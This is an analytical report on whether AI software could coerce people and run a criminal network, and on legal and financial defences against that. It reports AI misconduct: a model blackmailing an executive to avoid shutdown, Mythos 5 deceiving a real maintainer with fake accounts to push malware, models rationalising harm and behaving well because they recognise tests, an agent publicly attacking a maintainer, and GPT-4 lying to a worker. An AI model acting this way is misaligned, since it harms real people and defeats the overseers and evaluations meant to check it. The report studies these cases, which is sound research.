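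Critics found the set-up artificial. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and the affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a small set of emails, so a model could easily guess what kind of story it was in. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

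The test also stops once the model sends its threat, so it measures whether a model will try blackmail, not whether blackmail would work. Unlike a mafia member, the executive can switch the blackmailer off. Suppose he values avoiding exposure at 200 and going ahead with the shutdown at 40. By the loyalty condition, he should give in only if the chance of exposure after a refusal is at least 0.2. If he had a 0.9 chance of cutting the program's access before it wrote to anyone, the chance of exposure would be 0.1, and he should refuse. Giving in would also leave the program running with the secret in its files, able to use it again the next time someone wanted to replace it.

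### Newer models and the problem of recognition

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test.

A perfect score on a famous test is hard to interpret, however. Newspapers around the world described the scenario, and a model that recognizes it may behave well for that reason alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's report that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test. The figure gives some idea of how often a model suspects that a scenario is staged, though it isn't specific to blackmail.

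Teaching a model good rules doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the test, either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution that included avoiding harm and being honest, then ran the 2025 test suite on it. A version trained on a constitution that derived its rules from a deeper value took harmful actions about as often as the original model. Two other versions, trained on rules given without reasons or on rules justified only by the constitution's authority, took them somewhat more often. The model is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its results can't predict how those would behave. But they show that open models, which anyone can download and retrain, may not share the improvement that Anthropic reports.

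More convincing tests are one way around the recognition problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as coding assistants inside an imaginary AI laboratory, and in some versions the model faced replacement. The models could not reliably tell these scenes from records of real use. The study found no confirmed case of sabotage in four models, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. This is reassuring about how models react to replacement, but the study tested only for sabotage of research and gave the models no secret to exploit.

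Smith and colleagues found that threats swayed other AI agents less than persuasion or deception did. Instructing an agent to use threats raised the approval rate for its proposals by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. The ranking may not hold for people, who, unlike AI agents, have bodies and families to fear for.

### A model that pressed a software maintainer

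The clearest case of an AI system pressing a real person came from a hacking test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave several models a puzzle that required them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Its staff had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of the model's 43 runs.

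In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target network used software from a project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It looked up the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code, and created several false identities to press one maintainer to accept it. It also emailed the developer, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

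SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that an outsider, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, then warned the maintainer that the change would install malware, and that Mythos 5 tried to discredit Demir from a separate fake account. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model's objection: "I don't think your warning is fair." Mythos 5 also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an honest mistake and appeared to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back.

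The maintainer never approved the change. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 kept going until it had used up the amount of text the run allowed.

UK AISI gave the model the goal of solving the puzzle, but nobody told it to deceive anyone. Some instructions mistakenly barred the model from the part of the network it needed for the solution, and a model with no permitted way to finish may be more likely to look for a forbidden one. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

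This was deception and social pressure, and the reports describe no threat. The maintainer lost nothing by refusing, since Mythos 5 had no secret to release and no enforcer to send. An AI can invent supporters with much less effort than a human fraudster can, but they help only if the target cares what they think. Here, one real stranger who opened the code in an isolated environment and looked at what it did counted for more than all of them. The bank employee in Gujarat who ended a digital arrest by calling the police played a similar role.

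### Did the model know that its target was real?

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model reasoned at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real". Even so, the model seems to have concluded that the developers were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out how much evidence would have stopped the model. A model on a long task periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also stopped it at the same point and asked what it thought.

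Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

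Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 argued, for example, that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants showed that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep one too. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which meant the model could carry on. They think the model's most likely motive was a drive to finish the assigned task. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately produced something similar by rewarding their rule-trained models for answering disguised harmful requests. For 92% of their harmful answers, the models first argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the same model without the rules.

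This habit would handicap a software principal as well as endanger its targets. If a program can persuade itself that someone isn't real, or that a promise doesn't cover the present case, little stops it from harming people who followed its instructions, which means a high *r* in the loyalty condition. A human boss may also be treacherous, but members can judge him by years of conduct, while a program might reason differently in the next run.

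### How common the conduct is

To see whether the case was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking puzzles, each with a tempting outside target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to that target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 0% to 1%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models did and that it also created fake identities.

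Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results it received were fabricated. It might act differently with real people, though attacking the outsider was against its instructions whether or not the people were real.

The models also stopped for different reasons. When Claude Opus 5 stopped, it mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside its task. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing the checks for opening an account. A model that stops because of practical obstacles would presumably attack more often as it became more capable, or if somebody offered to open the account for it.

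Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, XenoSpectrum reports, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they noticed they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly true. The newer models' behaviour in long, unwatched tasks would be better evidence than another staged test.

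In one run, a Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login details in a public place, along with offers of cooperation, and agents in later runs found and used them. A program that needs accomplices for online work can apparently get them from copies of itself, without paying or frightening anyone. It would therefore have reason to coerce people mainly for jobs that software can't do, such as physical work or tasks that require a legal identity.

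### Punishment after a refusal

A few months earlier, in February 2026, another volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent looked into his history and tried to hurt him by publishing an article on its own blog that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Milli Chronicle (2026), reporting on a study of AI misconduct in everyday use, lists Rathbun among systems that tried to influence or pressure users, although Shambaugh had never used the agent and had no control over it.

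Its anonymous operator later came forward and said that the agent was supposed to contribute to scientific software with little supervision, and that nobody had ordered the attack. If that is true, the operator set the general goal and the agent chose the method. The account cannot be checked independently, and an operator who had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to deny it.

Shambaugh did not give in. He published his own account, and the agent posted an apology within days. The agent had made no threat in advance and did not offer to withdraw the article if he accepted the code, so it punished him without trying to bargain. The article could still work as a threat to others, because a maintainer who has read about Shambaugh may hesitate before rejecting the next agent's code, much as a shopkeeper may pay after seeing another shop burn. But the article used only public material,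 which kept *H* low, and a person with a good reputation and a sympathetic audience could answer it, while someone with a real secret would have been in a weaker position.

### Criminals who extort with AI

AI systems have taken part in real extortion when a human criminal supplied the goal. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped the criminal break in, used the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the demands.

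This is the strongest evidence that AI reduces the labor needed to make threats. Anthropic thought the job would once have needed a team, and the campaign seems to have taken about a month. It also fits the earlier argument that it is easier to threaten many targets with exposure than with violence.

But the criminal wanted a single payment from each victim and had no use for their labour or loyalty. Anthropic did not disclose whether anyone paid. An organization that did pay would still have had to trust the criminal to delete every copy, which is a poor basis for a long relationship. A human was also behind the scheme, and the police could in principle arrest that person.

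### Agents that hire people

Most dealings between AI agents and the people who work for them involve money and no threats. An early example comes from tests that OpenAI commissioned before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers asked the model to get past a check meant to keep out robots, and it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it was a person with poor eyesight. The worker helped, and their dealings ended after that one task. A researcher relayed the messages, so the model was less independent than many retellings suggest.

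AI agents can now post jobs for people directly, without a go-between, on a website called RentAHuman. Krook describes jobs such as taking a photograph, tasting a food product and assessing a high school's quality in Haiti. One agent posted a job for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook considers the site largely a demonstration, and notes that some users call it a scam.

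*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* gives a better idea of who is hiring on the site. Of 303 jobs, 99 (about a third) came through the channels that software uses. People could have typed in the rest by hand. Some of the jobs looked abusive, including ones that involved impersonation or getting round identity checks, and these typically paid $25. A person who accepts such a job is a paid helper and may not know what it is for. Nothing in the study suggests that an agent threatened anyone.

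The journalist Reece Rogers tried to find work there for *Wired* in February 2026. An AI agent offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office. Rogers accepted, but stopped replying after discovering that the errand was an advertisement for a start-up. The agent sent ten follow-up messages in less than a day, some of them to a work email address. Rogers ignored them and faced no consequences. The agent could be more persistent than most human employers would be, but it had no way to compel a worker who had lost interest.

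### Agents that manage people

The longest working relationships between AI agents and people come from trials of AI managers, many of them run by Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents handle real businesses. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and Andon employees restocked the shelves on its orders. The model once referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the model's replies became irritable and it threatened to find another company to restock the shop.

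That may be the plainest threat an AI manager has made to a real worker, but it was empty. Andon's staff were running the experiment, so they had no reason to fear losing the job and could have switched the manager off.

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people. They were legally employed by Andon Labs, which guaranteed their wages, so Luna could not take away their income. A café in Stockholm also opened that spring with an AI manager called Mona, and its baristas received messages outside working hours.

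People evidently take everyday orders from software for weeks at a time, as the laboratory experiments on obedience to machine supervisors would suggest. But they do so as ordinary employees who can resign, with a human company behind the software. The trials therefore can't show what would happen if an agent tried to keep somebody who wanted to leave, and no responsible company would test that.

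### No known case of lasting control over several people

| Case | Who set the goal | Threat to a real person | Did the person comply? | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a TaskRabbit worker, 2023 | Safety testers | None, but the model lied | Yes | One errand |
| Data extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | A criminal | Yes, to at least 17 organizations | Not disclosed | About a month in all |
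| MJ Rathbun and a maintainer, 2026 | An operator, who denied ordering the attack | Public attack with no earlier threat | No | Days |
| Mythos 5 and a maintainer, 2026 | UK AISI set the puzzle; the model chose the target | None reported; deception and pressure | No | 34.5 hours |
| RentAHuman flower delivery, 2026 | A start-up | None, but repeated messages | No | About a day |
| Shop managed by Luna, 2026 | Andon Labs | None known | Yes, as paid staff | Open-ended |

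There appears to be no documented case of an AI system that kept several coerced people under its control, whether on behalf of a criminal or to pursue a goal of its own. In the cases where people complied, the software had paid them or lied to them. The two maintainers whom agents pressed hardest both refused, and neither agent had serious leverage over them.

The case closest to lasting personal influence involved affection. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Krook recounts that Chail had told a companion chatbot called Sarai about the plan, and that it replied with praise and reassured him when he had doubts. The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail, who was mentally ill, came up with the plan himself and acted alone, and the chatbot agreed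 with him without giving him orders. Still, the case suggests that software could create a feeling of attachment, as mafias do through kinship and ritual.

The absence of evidence is somewhat informative here, because some organizations have begun to search their own records. After its incident, UK AISI started auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four break-ins to outside computer systems that the company already knew about, and nothing similar or worse.

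Neither search was aimed at coerced networks, though. Anthropic's search covered its own tests, training and internal logs, and started from signs of internet access. It would have missed a model that threatened someone through an ordinary customer's email account, and anything a criminal did with a downloaded model on a private computer, where no company keeps logs.

Victims might not be able to report such a case accurately either. A person under digital arrest believes the caller is a police officer, and a teenager who takes a job over Telegram rarely learns who is paying. If software had written the messages, victims would probably still describe a human criminal. Police would have to seize the account or the computer behind it to learn that software wrote them.

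## Which enforcement tasks could software perform?

A criminal organization has to find recruits, vet them, watch them, reward and punish them, settle their quarrels and survive the loss of its leaders. An AI running one would need all of this done too, though it could hire people for some of it. No AI system is known to have kept a coerced network together, so any conclusion has to rely on evidence about people.

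| Task | What it takes | Could software do it? | Where people are still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding recruits | Reaching many strangers cheaply | Yes | Hardly anywhere |
| Vetting | Predicting how someone will act under pressure | Poorly | Vouching for a candidate |
| Watching | Noticing bad work and betrayal | Well for typed work, less well for the rest | Checking physical work |
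| Rewarding | Money, and a reason to expect it | Yes for pay, doubtful for rank and belonging | Giving members a group to belong to |
| Punishing | Harming the disobedient and sparing the rest | Yes for exposure, no for violence | Carrying out any violence |
| Settling disputes | A ruling that both sides accept | Untested | Perhaps judging complaints against the software |
| Surviving the loss of a leader | A successor with the same knowledge, money and authority | Probably better than people can, but untested | Holding property and some accounts |

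### Recruiting and vetting

Finding recruits is the easiest of these tasks. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that a typical job there drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815. Human gangs also find recruits easily. ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) quotes a senior European law enforcement official who said the practice of recruiting children was "spreading like wildfire".

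However, people who apply for a job do not always end up doing it. Employers on RentAHuman had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer, and people who apply for paid work can withdraw when they learn what it involves.

Vetting is much harder for software. To vet recruits, Cosa Nostra relied on a member who had worked with the candidate, and an FBI agent still infiltrated the Bonanno family. Software can check a stranger's documents and read what they have published, but neither will reveal a careful undercover officer. In the RCMP article, Campana calls local recruitment a weak form of hostage-taking, presumably because the group knows where a local recruit's family lives. The jobs on RentAHuman covered 46 countries, and most workers could do them from anywhere, so an employer there would rarely have that leverage over workers.

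Gangs that order attacks by message seem to have accepted poor vetting. ASIS International quotes Europol's assessment that organizers sometimes find helpers in group chats for a single task, and that inexperienced, badly informed attackers are more likely to hurt the wrong people. Software could likewise hire many people instead of vetting them carefully, but each one is another possible informer. If 2% of recruits would go to the police, the chance that at least one does is 18% among ten recruits and 64% among fifty.

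### Watching and rewarding

Scam compounds got captives to do careful work because supervisors could read everything the captives typed, and software could do that more cheaply. Software can't check for itself whether a parcel reached the right address, but it can pay a person to check. One automated system on RentAHuman posted at least seven jobs that asked people to phone an organization and send the answers to an address where software collected them, apparently with no human reading them.

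A hired checker can lie, though, and hiring a second one adds another witness. Even if the software could monitor members perfectly, it would still have to find defectors and have someone punish them.

Software should be well suited to paying people, but the record on RentAHuman is poor. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no place filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a job required and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* suggests that some employers collect the work during the application and then disappear. This was a single test on a new site where few jobs led to a hire, and the employer may well have been human. It still shows that a payment system built for software does not guarantee payment. The site holds the money in escrow until a job is complete, but that doesn't protect a worker whom the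 employer never formally accepts.

Software has less to offer besides money. In Krook's imagined pyramid scheme, the AI writes a fringe religion to inspire its followers. Chail's attachment to his chatbot makes this more plausible, but mafia-style rituals would probably work poorly on strangers hired online.

### Quarrels and lost leaders

A judge has to find out what happened and give a ruling that both sides accept. Software could hear a case at any hour and might already hold the messages in dispute. But Cosa Nostra's members had sworn to obey the people who judged them, while experiments suggest that people are reluctant to accept a machine's authority to punish. Recruits who never meet will also have few quarrels with one another, so most disputes will be with the software itself, over pay or a broken promise, and it would have to rule on its own conduct.

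Losing a leader is the one problem that software might handle better than any human group. In Mexico, murders rose after the authorities removed cartel leaders, possibly because members fought over the vacancy. Krook points out that AI agents can copy themselves and send information to one another. A copy could therefore take over at once with the same plans, leaving no vacancy to fight over.

The copy would still need the money, the accounts and the recruits' trust. If the police had seized the old account, recruits couldn't tell whether the next message came from the copy or from an officer, just as ANOM's users couldn't. A secret digital key could prove a message was genuine, but only until somebody seized the key. If two copies survived, both might issue orders and claim the same debts.

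Krook also describes chains of AI agents organized like terrorist cells, in which each branch has little information about the others. This would limit what the police learn from seizing one branch, but it would also make recovery harder, because a surviving branch could not rebuild parts of the network it had no information about.

### Who controls the enforcers?

Software cannot physically hurt anyone, so violence requires a human enforcer, who may not obey. He could warn the target, keep an advance payment and do nothing, or start extorting the recruits for his own profit. If the software threatens him to prevent this, it needs a second enforcer to carry out the threat, and a third to control the second. Human groups can end this chain by using the boss's relatives or old friends, who are loyal for reasons other than fear.

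One reply is that enforcers only need to be paid, as they are in Europe's trade in hired violence, which the Associated Press compares to a gig economy. An attacker who does one job for a fee and never learns who ordered it doesn't need to be loyal.

This works reasonably well for a single attack. Keeping a whole network in fear is harder, because members must believe that whenever one of them leaves, an attacker will be available and will find the right person. Software might do the recruiter's work, but somebody still has to handle weapons and transport, and the police can catch that person.

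Payment on completion gives the attacker a reason to do the job, but only if he trusts the software to pay. Instead of earning the fee, he could also give the state information in return for whatever it offers. An attacker hired for one job has no promotion or friendship to lose by informing, and leniency is worth a lot to someone facing a long sentence for violence.

The other reply is that exposure can replace violence, since releasing a secret needs no enforcer. But exposing a recruit's crimes uses up the threat, and it also gives the police a suspect who no longer has that secret to protect, resents the software and has a strong reason to bargain. If the recruit committed those crimes for the network, the evidence may also lead the police to other members.

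Threatening to reveal a private secret, such as an affair, avoids this drawback because the secret may not interest the police. But the threat works only on people who have such a secret, and only if the people they care about would believe it. As convincing fabrications become easier to make, denials become easier to believe. The threat of exposure could therefore frighten some individuals into complying, but it would not work on everyone in a sizable group.

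### Could recruits believe a program's promises?

A recruit also has to expect that the software will pay what it promised and leave obedient people alone. Rulers have a similar problem. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs captains to defeat his rivals. He promises them a share of the revenue, but once he has won he can keep all of it, and no higher authority can make him pay.

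In Myerson's numerical example, revenue is 90 per period, a rival appears every five periods on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side wins half the time, and a captain will fight for an income of 2.5 per period. The leader then pays out 75 and keeps 15 per period, which is worth 100 to him after accounting for future battles and giving later income less weight. If he cheats all his captains, he keeps the full 90 until the next rival defeats him, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

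Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet and can depose the leader at once if they learn he has cheated one of them. Cheating then gains him nothing, so the captains can believe his promises. Without a court, each captain deals with the leader alone and cannot see how he treats the rest. The leader still has some reason to pay people he will need again, but in Myerson's example he can't raise any support once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

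When recruits know only the software that gives them orders, its threats are stronger because unhappy recruits cannot leave together, but its promises are weaker because no recruit can find out whether the others were paid. The software would have to trade stronger threats against more credible promises. Mafias face the same tradeoff, but their members know one another well enough to hear how the boss has treated people.

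Paying in advance partly solves this problem. In Myerson's model, a leader without a court can replace lost captains if he first pays each newcomer all the income expected before the next battle, which is five periods' worth in the example. A well-funded program could do something similar, but Myerson's leader pays people who will fight beside him, while strangers online could take the advance and disappear.

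The model is about rewards, but a coerced recruit may care more about whether the demands will end. Suppose someone would lose 100 if a secret came out and 20 by doing the errand demanded of them, and that refusing guarantees exposure. Obeying is better if the demands then stop. But let *d* be the chance that the software returns with a new demand that the person would refuse. Obeying then means an average loss of 20 + 100*d*, which is less than 100 only if *d* is below 0.8. If the errand means a loss of 50, *d* must be below 0.5. So the more the software demands, the more the person has to trust that the demands will stop. A human blackmailer's victim needs this trust too, but the blackmailer may have relatives or freedom to lose if the victim retaliates.

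Software might be able to make binding commitments through smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, that holds money and releases it automatically when preset conditions are met. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), Juels, Kosba and Shi examined whether such contracts could let criminals deal with each other without trust. They found that contracts for digital goods, such as leaked secrets, were already practical. Contracts for physical crimes would depend on a reliable outside source of data, because a blockchain cannot detect whether a crime happened.

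Such a contract could show a recruit that the money exists and that the software cannot simply take it back. It would therefore help most with pay, and least when the work is hard to verify. Few recruits could read the code, so most would have to trust someone else's account of it. If the data the contract relied on were wrong, it might pay the wrong person or nobody, and the recruit would have no judge to appeal to.

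A promise to stop is much harder to put into code. A contract can lock up money, but it cannot prove that no copy of a secret remains, and it does not control another program that holds the same files. The software could deposit a sum that it would forfeit if it made another demand, but the recruit would have to prove that the new demand came from the same source, and an anonymous program could easily deny it.

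Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers. By the same reasoning, a rule that a program sets for itself does little to restrain it unless someone else has the power to act when the program breaks the rule. Recruits who could cut off the program's money would have that power, but so would the police if they recruited one of them.

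A good reputation could partly replace a pledge, but it requires a stable identity, which investigators can also follow. The busiest account using software channels on RentAHuman posted 20 jobs under three different names. But many recruits might never ask whether to trust a program, because they would not know they were dealing with one. The site labelled 300 of its 303 jobs as coming from a human, including every job that arrived through those channels. A recruit who believes the blackmailer is a person will hold the promise only to the low standard they would apply to a human blackmailer.

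### Would a capable AI bother with coercion?

Everyone whom a program threatens has a reason to inform on it. An AI able to run a coerced network could presumably also earn money, tell convincing lies or find people who share its aims. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which companies run by AI employ people to follow the AI's instructions, many of whom realize that robots could do the work if the law allowed it. The scenario is imaginary, so it is not evidence, but it illustrates how AI systems could get people to act for them through ordinary employment.

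For simple errands, threatening people could also cost more than paying them. The median price on RentAHuman was $25. Suppose that frightening a stranger into the same errand carried a 1% chance of an investigation that cost the software $10,000. The expected loss would be $100, four times the median price. Threats could cost less than payment for a serious crime, because people willing to commit it would demand far more money and many others would refuse at any price.

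Deception has a different weakness, because people who were tricked into helping have usually committed no crime and can go to the police when they find out. But Krook adds that a tasker who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided asking may be guilty. Krook also points out that if the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. Taskers who expect this may stay silent. The authorities would then be helping the software, much as they helped scam compounds by charging workers who escaped.

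Those who expect coercion to remain useful can point to short, single tasks, which give a frightened person fewer chances to talk. If the person has a 5% chance each day of confiding in someone who intervenes, the chance rises to 79% over thirty days. With ten such people acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is already 40% on the first day.

The remote cases mostly fit this pattern. Callers apparently got Russian pensioners to set fires within days, and a single conversation with a bank employee ended the digital arrest of a couple in Gujarat. The Bengaluru victim obeyed for about six months, but she was alone and only had to send money. These callers also lied about who they were, so their success is evidence for deception at least as much as for coercion. Nobody has shown how often a threat with no lie behind it would still work after the victim had a conversation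 like the one with the bank employee.

### The case for and the case against

Krook makes the most developed case that software could run a criminal operation, and Bengio and Europol share the worry. The case is strongest if the operation does not resemble a mafia. A program that used each person once would not need lasting loyalty, and it would only have to keep its promises until the next payment. It could find people, pay them, check digital work, keep operating after a seizure, and buy violence from an existing market. Threats would matter mainly when a paid helper tried to back out. Each part has some precedent, but nobody has documented them working together.

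Reuter and Paoli provide the best evidence that a network held together by fear would not last. The Colombian and Mexican syndicates they studied had more money, violence and reputation than any program has today, yet proved fragile when governments attacked them. Myerson gives a reason to expect such a network to stay small, since promises made separately to isolated people can support only a small force. Robert Bunker's doubts about abducted technicians suggest that coercion is also unreliable for skilled work, because captives can sabotage what they build. None of them was writing about AI, so applying their findings to software is an inference.

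These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Krook's taskers do separate jobs for pay and often do not know about the crime, while Reuter and Paoli studied organizations that had to survive arrests, betrayals and war. The evidence supports taking seriously now the possibility that software could hire a crew. It gives much less support to the idea that software could keep the same unwilling people for years, mainly because the software would depend on enforcers it could not control and promises it could not back. Robots that could physically punish people would remove the first obstacle, but recruits would still have no reason to believe that obedience would keep them safe.

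## What defenders could target

A recruit who has stopped believing a program's promises may still obey if leaving looks worse than staying. Governments, banks and technology companies can make leaving more attractive, and several already have, mostly through measures aimed at human traffickers and fraudsters. Nobody has tested these measures against a coerced network run by software. In the table, "analogy only" marks measures that lack direct evidence even against coercion by people.

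| What the measure attacks | Measure | Law in 2026? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor outside options | Leniency and witness protection | Yes, in Italy and the US, among others | National figures and experiments |
| Poor outside options | Not punishing trafficking victims for forced crimes | Yes, in England and Wales and the US | Case reviews and interviews |
| Hold of secrets | Removing intimate images within 48 hours | In force in the US, passed in the UK | Analogy only |
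| Isolation | Bank holds and questions about unusual transfers | Yes, in the UK and Singapore, among others | Individual cases |
| Trust inside the network | Conspiracy charges, informers, undercover work | Yes, in the US and elsewhere | Theory and experiments; analogy only for a boss nobody can meet |
| Access to workers | Identity checks on people who post jobs | No general duty | Analogy only |
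| Access to money and servers | Tracing and seizure | Yes, widely | Police cases |
| Careless users and developers | New forms of liability | Mostly proposals | Analogy only |

### A better way out

Someone who has carried drugs under threat has reason to fear the police as well as the gang. The defence of duress may not help, because English law requires a threat of death or serious injury. A person who obeyed to keep an affair secret cannot use it.

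Trafficking law is more generous. Under the non-punishment principle, which appears in Article 26 of the Council of Europe's anti-trafficking convention, states should not punish survivors for unlawful acts that their exploitation compelled them to commit (Helen Bamber Foundation, *When the law changes sides*, 2026). In England and Wales, section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 turns this into a defence. An adult is not guilty if slavery or exploitation compelled the crime and a reasonable person in the same situation would have had no realistic alternative. For a child, the crime only has to be a direct consequence of exploitation and something a reasonable person in the child's position would have done. The defence excludes the most serious crimes, such as sexual offences and serious violence. One purpose of the defence was to reassure victims that they could give evidence without fear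 of conviction, according to Kidd's *Evidence Review of the statutory defence for people trafficked for criminality* (2022).

The U.S. *Trafficking Survivors Relief Act* became law on January 23, 2026. Defendants in federal cases can now establish duress by showing that they were trafficking victims at the time of the crime. People already convicted of non-violent federal crimes can ask a court to cancel those convictions if the crimes were a direct result of trafficking. For violent crimes, a court can only shorten the sentence, and the Act offers no relief for violent crimes against children. Most states already had their own relief for survivors. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Federal expungement for survivors of human trafficking* lists only Minnesota, Alaska and Iowa as exceptions.

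It is unclear whether these laws would protect someone coerced by software. The American Act doesn't require anyone else to be arrested, which would help if the trafficker were a program. But both countries' laws depend on trafficking or exploitation, and a court might decide that blackmailing someone into delivering one parcel is neither.

The defence also has to be reliable to weaken a threat. Suppose a courier would gain 40 by leaving if he were not exposed. If he were exposed, he would lose 200 if prosecutors charged him but only 20 if they recognized him as a victim. If leaving is certain to expose him, he should leave only if the chance of recognition is above 89%. At 70%, he would lose 74 on average from exposure, so he stays.

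The British defence has not been very reliable. No agency counted how often defendants used it, so *The Modern Slavery Act 2015 Statutory Defence* (Bristow and Lomas, 2020) drew on more than 100 responses from practitioners, covering 200 cases. It found that some police officers never considered that a suspect might be a victim, while some prosecutors dropped cases as soon as a defendant raised the defence. *From Evidence to Action* (Heys, Darby and Barlow, 2026) still found inconsistent decisions. Professionals found it especially hard to recognize coercion that builds up slowly without immediate physical threats, which is the kind that software would be most likely to use.

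A failed defence can leave a victim worse off. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *GRETA Report Highlights Ongoing Concerns About the Criminalisation of Exploited Children* (2026) reports that Council of Europe experts found some victims had lost their official protection after being convicted of crimes they committed as part of their trafficking. The American law is too new to judge. ILRC's *New Federal Post-Conviction Relief for Survivors of Human Trafficking* (2026) had no examples of successful motions under it by June. Freedom Network USA's *Summary and Analysis of the Trafficking Survivors Relief Act (TSRA)* (2026) warns that courts have not settled which federal crimes count as violent, and that survivors who never sought help may struggle to find a professional willing to testify for them.

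The defence for trafficking victims may also let guilty people escape conviction. Once a defendant in England or Wales raises it, prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors told Bristow and Lomas's review that this could be impossible, and proposed that defendants should have to prove their claims. The review did not support the change. It had found only a few false claims, and many more cases in which real victims had also committed serious crimes. It did find that gangs were adapting, because a mistaken belief that trafficking victims have complete immunity makes them attractive as drug couriers. An AI could use the same belief to reassure recruits.

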